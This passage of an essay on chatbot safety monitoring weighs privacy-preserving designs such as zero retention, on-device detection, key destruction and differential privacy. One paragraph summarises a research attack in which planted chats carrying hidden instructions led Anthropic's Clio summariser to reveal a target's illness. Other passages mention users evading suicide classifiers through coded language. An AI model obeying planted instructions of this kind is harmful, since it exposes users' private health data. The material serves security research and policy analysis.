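The other eleven took no precautions. Some trusted the company, some thought precautions were futile, and seven said immediate relief mattered more than a distant risk. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 18 US adults they followed for six months through interviews, diaries and focus groups. Participants knew about the privacy risks but kept using chatbots, often because they couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden friends. Fear of data reuse may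 therefore silence fewer chatbot users than pilots. But given these reasons, users who keep talking have not necessarily accepted the risk freely.

People can tell an AI unusually private things. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK with conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. One participant had withheld information from his therapist but felt able to tell ChatGPT because he knew it wouldn't judge him. If people like him expected that an employer might see the results of safety monitoring, they could lose the only place where they say such things. The study excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, who might have more to lose from a flag.

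Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 US users of ChatGPT. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT. Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which their chats were shared. The researchers randomly varied details such as the recipient (for example, a hospital, an insurance company or a government agency) and the purpose (for example, advertising or assessing mental health). Informed consent, anonymity and the removal of personal information affected how appropriate people found the sharing, but the recipient and purpose had no detectable effect.

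This result is awkward for the rules view, because purpose limitation assumes people care what their data is for. But participants may have disliked all the sharing so much that the purpose hardly mattered. The scenarios were also about handing over conversations, so people might react differently if the purpose were to call an ambulance. Still, the result suggests that a company would reassure users more by asking first and removing names than by promising to use their data only for approved purposes.

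If fear does make people hide their distress, the detector gets worse at its original job. If a third of the 1,500 people at risk stopped mentioning suicide, or disguised it so well that the software couldn't recognise it, the detector would catch 900 people instead of 1,350 and miss 600 instead of 150. The number of people wrongly flagged would stay about the same, so the share of flags that are right would fall from 12% to 8%. An employer who started using flags would therefore make them less informative for every later employer, and a company that trained its next detector on the remaining conversations would have fewer real cases to train it on.

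The effect could be worse for violence. Someone who is seriously planning an attack has the strongest reason to hide it from a chatbot that might call the police, while people who are angry or writing a thriller have little reason to change what they type.

None of these four studies measured how much concealment weakens detection. Kwesi and colleagues relied on what people said about their habits and collected no chat logs, and Tran and colleagues recorded opinions about sharing, not what participants typed afterwards. In the Ash study, however, a real user had agreed on a code with the chatbot in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars, and colours for the level of danger. The classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in shapes and colours. The researchers don't say why the user invented the code, so it may have had nothing to do with privacy.

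AI companies are best placed to measure the effect. In late August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it may refer conversations to the police. It could compare how often users explicitly mentioned suicide in the weeks before and after, and check whether more of them switched to hints or fiction. It would have to allow for seasonal changes and new users. A fall in explicit mentions with no fall in hints would be a sign that people in distress had started to hide it.

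## Whether users can be protected without a reusable record

If people disguise their distress because they fear their data will be reused, a company that kept nothing worth reusing might detect more of it. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, opposes AI companies' surveillance of their users. He runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*). The largest AI companies intend to keep monitoring users, but they could store much less data. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the one that leaves the least behind. A company could combine several.

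| Design | What remains | Status at AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond in the conversation and store nothing | Nothing at the company | In use for some business customers and at a few privacy-focused chatbots |
| Detect risk on the user's device | A score on the phone | Proposal |
| Delete quickly by destroying keys | A readable record for days or weeks | Quick deletion is in use for ordinary chats; destroying the keys to safety flags is a proposal |
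| Store flags apart from identity | Text under a code, and perhaps a list linking codes to people | Partly in use at Google and Anthropic |
| Limit what a notice says | A notice about a named person on someone else's phone | In use at OpenAI |

### Responding in the conversation and storing nothing

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to die. A classifier scores the message while still in the server's memory, and the chatbot displays a crisis line and changes how it replies. When the exchange ends, the server discards the message and the score. This could meet the core duty in most state chatbot laws, though the operator would still need to keep a running total for its aggregate report.

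OpenAI offers something close to protection without a reusable record to eligible businesses that build products on its models. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps none of these customers' prompts or replies after processing a request, and its existing safety systems evaluate each interaction separately. However, OpenAI may keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. Consumers can use Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss privacy company Proton. Proton states on its *Lumo* page that it keeps no logs and that only the user's device can decode saved chats.

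This design gives up every protection that depends on another person. No reviewer reads the message, no parent or trusted contact hears about it, and nobody calls the police. The man in Palm Beach County who planned to shoot his former girlfriend might have received a reply urging him to get help, but OpenAI could not have reported him.

The company has no record to hand over, but the user may have one. Her saved chats are readable on her phone, and an employer's monitoring software could copy them from a work computer. She also has to trust the company to discard what it processes. Christakis describes two attempts to reduce the need for that trust, Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Both handle AI requests inside sealed hardware designed so that even the operator can't read the data. The two services already run at consumer scale, and outside experts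 can check the software Apple uses. They make it hard to argue that a large company has to be able to read what its AI processes, although neither detects suicide risk.

### Detection on the user's device

A company could also put the detector on the phone. A small classifier would check each message before the phone encrypted and sent it, and would display the crisis line itself. By keeping a running score, it could detect that someone's messages had grown darker over three weeks without the company seeing any of them. Apple's Communication Safety feature already does something similar for nude pictures sent to children. The iPhone analyses the picture, blurs it and offers advice without alerting Apple.

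No major AI company appears to run its suicide detector this way, though OpenAI has a plan that might involve it. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a long-term roadmap under which nobody else, not "even OpenAI", could read a user's messages. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers.

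In *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, Barczentewicz expects people to ask whether that detection would run on the device or inside sealed hardware. The answer matters because reviewers can read an encrypted conversation only if some part of the system can send them a readable copy, and whoever controls that part can change what it sends. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it planned to have iPhones check photos for known child abuse images and report matches. Security researchers warned that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. A detector that only displays a phone number sends no reports, so it is much less open to this pressure.

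On-device detection has drawbacks even when it works as intended. The company can't see which messages the classifier misread, so it has trouble improving the classifier. People can extract the classifier from the app and try different wordings until one goes undetected. The running score also remains on the phone, where a partner who knows the passcode or police with a warrant could find it.

### What exposure notification gave up

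During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps tested keeping sensitive data on phones on a very large scale. Singapore's TraceTogether relied on a central server that could link people's codes to their identities, and the police were able to use its data. In Apple and Google's exposure notification system, the phones matched the codes themselves.

In *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues (2022) describe a protocol they helped design, which heavily influenced Google and Apple's Covid-19 exposure notification system. Each phone creates a secret key every day and uses it to generate random-looking codes. It broadcasts one code at a time over Bluetooth, switching to a new one several times an hour, and nearby phones store the codes they receive.

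Suppose Ana sits near Ben on a train and tests positive two days later. The health authority authorises her to report the result, and her phone uploads its keys for the days when she may have been infectious. Ben's phone regularly downloads the keys of everyone who has reported a positive test, works out which codes those keys produced, and compares them with the codes it has stored. It finds Ana's, estimates from the signal strength how close the two phones were and for how long, and warns Ben if the exposure was serious enough. The server has no record that they met, so police who seized it would find keys from infected people's phones but no names or list of contacts.

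The system could still leak Ana's test result through network traffic. Only people who had tested positive uploaded keys, so anyone watching the network could learn her result from the upload alone. Developers therefore had phones send dummy uploads too. A chatbot that contacted a crisis service only when its user was suicidal would need similar dummy traffic.

Health authorities lost a lot of useful information. *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification* (Masel, Petrie and colleagues, 2023) explains that contact tracers could not use the system to pair cases or identify superspreading events. Scientists also lost a way to track changes in the virus's incubation period. *Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* adds that governments lacked aggregate data on who was exposed, when and where, which could have helped them target policies. Petrie proposed letting people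 share more data if they had received a warning, tested positive and given explicit consent, but Apple rejected the change as a threat to privacy. *Privacy versus Public Health?* goes further, arguing that a central server holding pseudonymised data would have made the apps more effective.

Even without that information, the system seems to have saved many lives. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* estimates that contact tracing by the app, which used the Apple and Google system, averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000) in its first year.

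More people might have benefited if more had joined, because a warning required both people to have the app. At Germany's adoption rate of about 34%, the app could cover only around 12% of random encounters. In Singapore, more than 90% of people joined the less private system, even before the government required it for entry to public spaces. Masel and colleagues conclude that trust in government predicted adoption better than privacy did. Troncoso and colleagues concede that only experts understood their protections and that most users struggled to believe an app wasn't collecting data. Frightened users might likewise not believe an AI company that said it had stopped keeping flags.

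The comparison suits suicide detection better than violence detection. Ben wants to know that he may be infected, and some people in a crisis will welcome a helpline number, but someone planning a shooting won't want a private warning from his phone.

### Short retention and destroyed keys

If a person is going to review a conversation, the company has to keep it for at least a few hours or days. Deleting it afterwards is hard because copies spread to backups and other data centres. The company can avoid tracking down every copy by encrypting each flagged conversation with its own key, which need only be 32 bytes long, and storing the keys separately. Once it destroys a key, every encrypted copy of that conversation becomes unreadable.

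Short retention is already common for ordinary chats. OpenAI may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025), and Christakis found a similar period for private chats with Grok, xAI's chatbot. But Anthropic keeps flagged chats and their scores much longer, so the records that would be most useful in a fitness judgment last longest. Christakis writes that keeping the scores helps Anthropic see whether a classifier has begun to flag more or fewer conversations. A daily total would show that too, without needing to be linked to anyone's account.

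If flags arrive at a steady rate, a company that keeps each one for 30 days holds about one eighty-fifth as many as a company that keeps them for seven years. A hacker or a firm that bought the first company would therefore get far fewer flags.

Once the key is destroyed, the company can't recognise patterns that develop over more than 30 days or answer questions that arise later. A 30-day record of the Tumbler Ridge account would have been gone long before the shooting. During the 30 days, police with a warrant could obtain the conversation, and so could a thief who stole both the data and the key. Destroying the key also doesn't erase a readable copy that a reviewer has exported or the police already have.

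### Flags stored apart from identity

A company that wants to keep flagged text longer can remove the user's name. It stores the text under a random code and keeps the list that links codes to accounts in a separate system, which a different team controls. A reviewer judges the conversation without knowing whose it is, and a second person has to approve any search for the account. If nobody needs help, the company deletes the entry linking the code to the account.

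Google and Anthropic do part of this. Christakis reports that Google disconnects Gemini chats from the user's account before people review them, and that Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID. One drawback is that Gemini users can't access the reviewed copy to delete it.

Separating the text from the account delays help in an emergency, because staff have to find the account first. If the company has deleted the link between them, it can't warn anyone or enforce a ban. The text may still identify its writer, since people name their employers, children and doctors when they describe a crisis. And if one company holds both the text and the list linking it to accounts, a court can order it to produce both.

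Giving the list to an independent trustee would make that harder. Airlines' flight-recorder programmes similarly rely on a gatekeeper from the pilots' side. No major AI company appears to have such an arrangement. The trustee would also need protection against deception, because police in Mainz got around a similar division of control by persuading a health office to invent an infection.

### Notices that contain only what a contact needs

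When a company alerts someone outside it about a user, the alert becomes a record that names the user and that the company no longer controls. The company can limit the harm by including little detail in the alert. OpenAI already leaves transcripts out of its notices to trusted contacts.

The notice could include even less detail. "Maya may need support today, please call her" would prompt the same phone call without creating a written statement that Maya had discussed suicide. However, a contact who didn't know the reason might wait until the weekend. A company could instead give the reason in a message that disappears after the contact opens it, although they could still take a screenshot.

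OpenAI sends these notices by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the ChatGPT app. An email may stay in the contact's inbox for years, where relatives who share the password could read it. If the contact is Maya's former husband, he could present the notice in a custody case. But Maya chooses her contact, so she can pick someone with no reason to use the notice against her.

### Publishing a count that hides each person

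The yearly totals that regulators want contain no names, but an exact total can still reveal whether a particular person was counted. Suppose a company reports that 1,350 users received a crisis referral last year. Someone who already knew who 1,349 of them were could use that figure to find out whether Maya was the last.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the figure. The amount of noise depends on how much one person can change the count and on a privacy parameter, ε, with smaller values giving stronger protection. If the company counts each user at most once, Maya can change the total by 1. With ε = 1, the company draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and has a sharp peak there, with a scale of 1/ε = 1. The standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4.

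The company might then publish 1,352. The published figure will be within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time, and the typical error is around 0.1% of the count, too small for a regulator to notice. Any given figure is at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely with Maya in the data as without her, so someone who began with a 50% suspicion about her could end up at most 73% sure. If that is too much, the company could set ε at 0.1, which would limit the suspicion to 52.5% while keeping the noise to about 1% of the count.

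To count each user only once, the company has to keep a list for a year of everyone it has counted, and that list is itself sensitive. It could instead delete the list every month and accept that one person might be counted up to 12 times. The noise would then need a standard deviation of about 17, still barely more than 1% of 1,350. The method works less well for small groups: in a county with two referrals, even the original noise would make the figure almost useless.

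The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, but using it for chatbot referrals is still a proposal. It would protect the published figure but leave in place any underlying records the company kept. It also wouldn't correct the detector's mistakes, which matter far more than the noise differential privacy adds. Hanson warns that companies will struggle to report accurately because their systems miss people who only hint at suicide. False alarms inflate the figure, and a published total wouldn't show how many of the people it counts needed help.

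### Anthropic's Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious Anthropic tool for learning from conversations in bulk. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, while leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. Claude then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that contain private information. An analyst might see that thousands of people asked for help debugging code, but would not see their messages.

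Clio has helped Anthropic find mistakes in its safety classifiers. The classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted advice on CVs and job applications, possibly because these documents contain a lot of personal information. An employer who used those flags to screen applicants would have rejected some of them for seeking help with their applications. Clio also found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

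Clio has no mathematical guarantee like the one for the referral count, because its output is text, which is hard to add noise to. Tamkin and colleagues instead relied on several layers of protection. When they tested Clio on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) then attacked a local copy of the system using invented medical chats. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted similar chats so that the software would group them with the target's. The planted chats also contained hidden instructions to reveal the target's illness in the summary. This worked in up to 65% of cases, and the illnesses it extracted were almost always correct. Annamalai and colleagues argue that such tools need formal privacy guarantees, which a system called Urania already has.

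Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, considers the attack possible but impractical. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it points out that the attacker wouldn't know in advance which weeks a study would cover, and that the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic. Anthropic also gave privacy testers at Imperial College London the results of three outside studies, and the testers could not identify any user in the two weeks they had. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn enough about a study to plant chats. The attack is probably too much trouble for an ordinary employer, but a formal guarantee would protect users without anyone having to guess how determined an attacker is.

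Clio also can't do the main job of safety monitoring, because it looks for patterns across many conversations and may miss a single person in danger. Its summaries sometimes overstate safety problems, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind the summaries.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Clio reduces how much researchers see, but Anthropic still keeps the original conversations on its servers and could lose them or hand them over.

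### Risks that appear only over many conversations

OpenAI's main argument for looking beyond a single exchange is that some dangers develop gradually. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced changes to help ChatGPT detect subtle or evolving signs of risk. A system that retains nothing from past conversations can't detect risks that develop across them.

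A running score on the phone would be a partial answer. OpenAI is working on another, called Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026 for business customers whose data it doesn't retain. Help Net Security describes two versions. In one, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In the other, which is still in development, OpenAI stores the content but the customer holds the encryption keys. In both, automated systems look for misuse and return only limited safety signals.

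This would keep transcripts away from OpenAI's staff, which is an improvement. But the signal alone might be enough for an employer deciding about a job. If OpenAI attached "repeated signs of violent intent" to an account and kept it for years, that label would be as reusable as any other safety flag. The signals would therefore also need short retention periods.

Some patterns can't be detected from the data on any one phone. Clio detected a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, though no single conversation broke the rules. Companies have a good case for comparing accounts to catch that kind of abuse. The case is weaker for suicide risk, because the relevant history usually belongs to one person and could stay on that person's device.

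### Deletion and accountability

A user wrongly banned for violent content needs to know which messages led to the ban, and the company's reviewers can't reconsider the decision if those messages have been deleted. The company could keep the conversation encrypted until the appeal deadline, then destroy the key. It could also give the user a digitally signed copy, which would prove later what the messages said, much as NASA's stamped strip proves that a pilot filed a report. The user could keep or delete the copy, though a court might order her to produce it.

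Lawsuits are harder because they can begin years later. Adam Raine's parents, for example, rely on the flags on his messages in their lawsuit against OpenAI. If OpenAI had discarded the scores, the family could still have used his saved chats to show what he wrote, and an expert could have run an archived version of the classifier on them to see what it would have flagged. OpenAI would have to keep the old software, but that contains far less about users than a store of scores does. The test would not prove that anyone at the company had seen a warning. And if only the user's device could decrypt the chats, a family without the passcode might have nothing to test.

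American companies must also preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if their deletion schedule would otherwise remove it. A company that learned of a user's death might therefore have to keep the flags it still had. This protects families only if the company learns of the death before the flags are deleted.

A court can order a company to keep data it promised to delete. Axios reported that the order in the *New York Times* case covered even temporary chats. A judge could also order a company to stop destroying encryption keys. The best protection is for the company never to hold the key, because it could then preserve only scrambled text. A judge could still order a user to unlock that text, but the order would affect one person rather than millions who have no connection to the dispute.

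A company that keeps nothing also can't prove that it showed a hotline number to a particular person on a particular night. Exposure notification had a similar problem. Troncoso and colleagues acknowledge that its strong privacy kept them from immediately collecting statistics to show that it worked. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Answers in the App Store* (2023) found the overall effect of Britain's contact-tracing apps unclear, partly because of gaps in the evidence. Troncoso and colleagues recommend building private ways to measure effectiveness into such systems from the start. The estimate for England and Wales came from anonymised, aggregated data, which shows that effectiveness can be measured privately.

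For chatbots, the equivalent would be a noisy public count combined with regular tests. Auditors could open accounts, write messages at different levels of risk and record how often the chatbot offered help. Lawmakers could make good results a defence in court, so that companies didn't need a file on every user to protect themselves. A bereaved family might reasonably object that showing the hotline in 98% of tests would help the company in court even if the chatbot hadn't shown it to their son.
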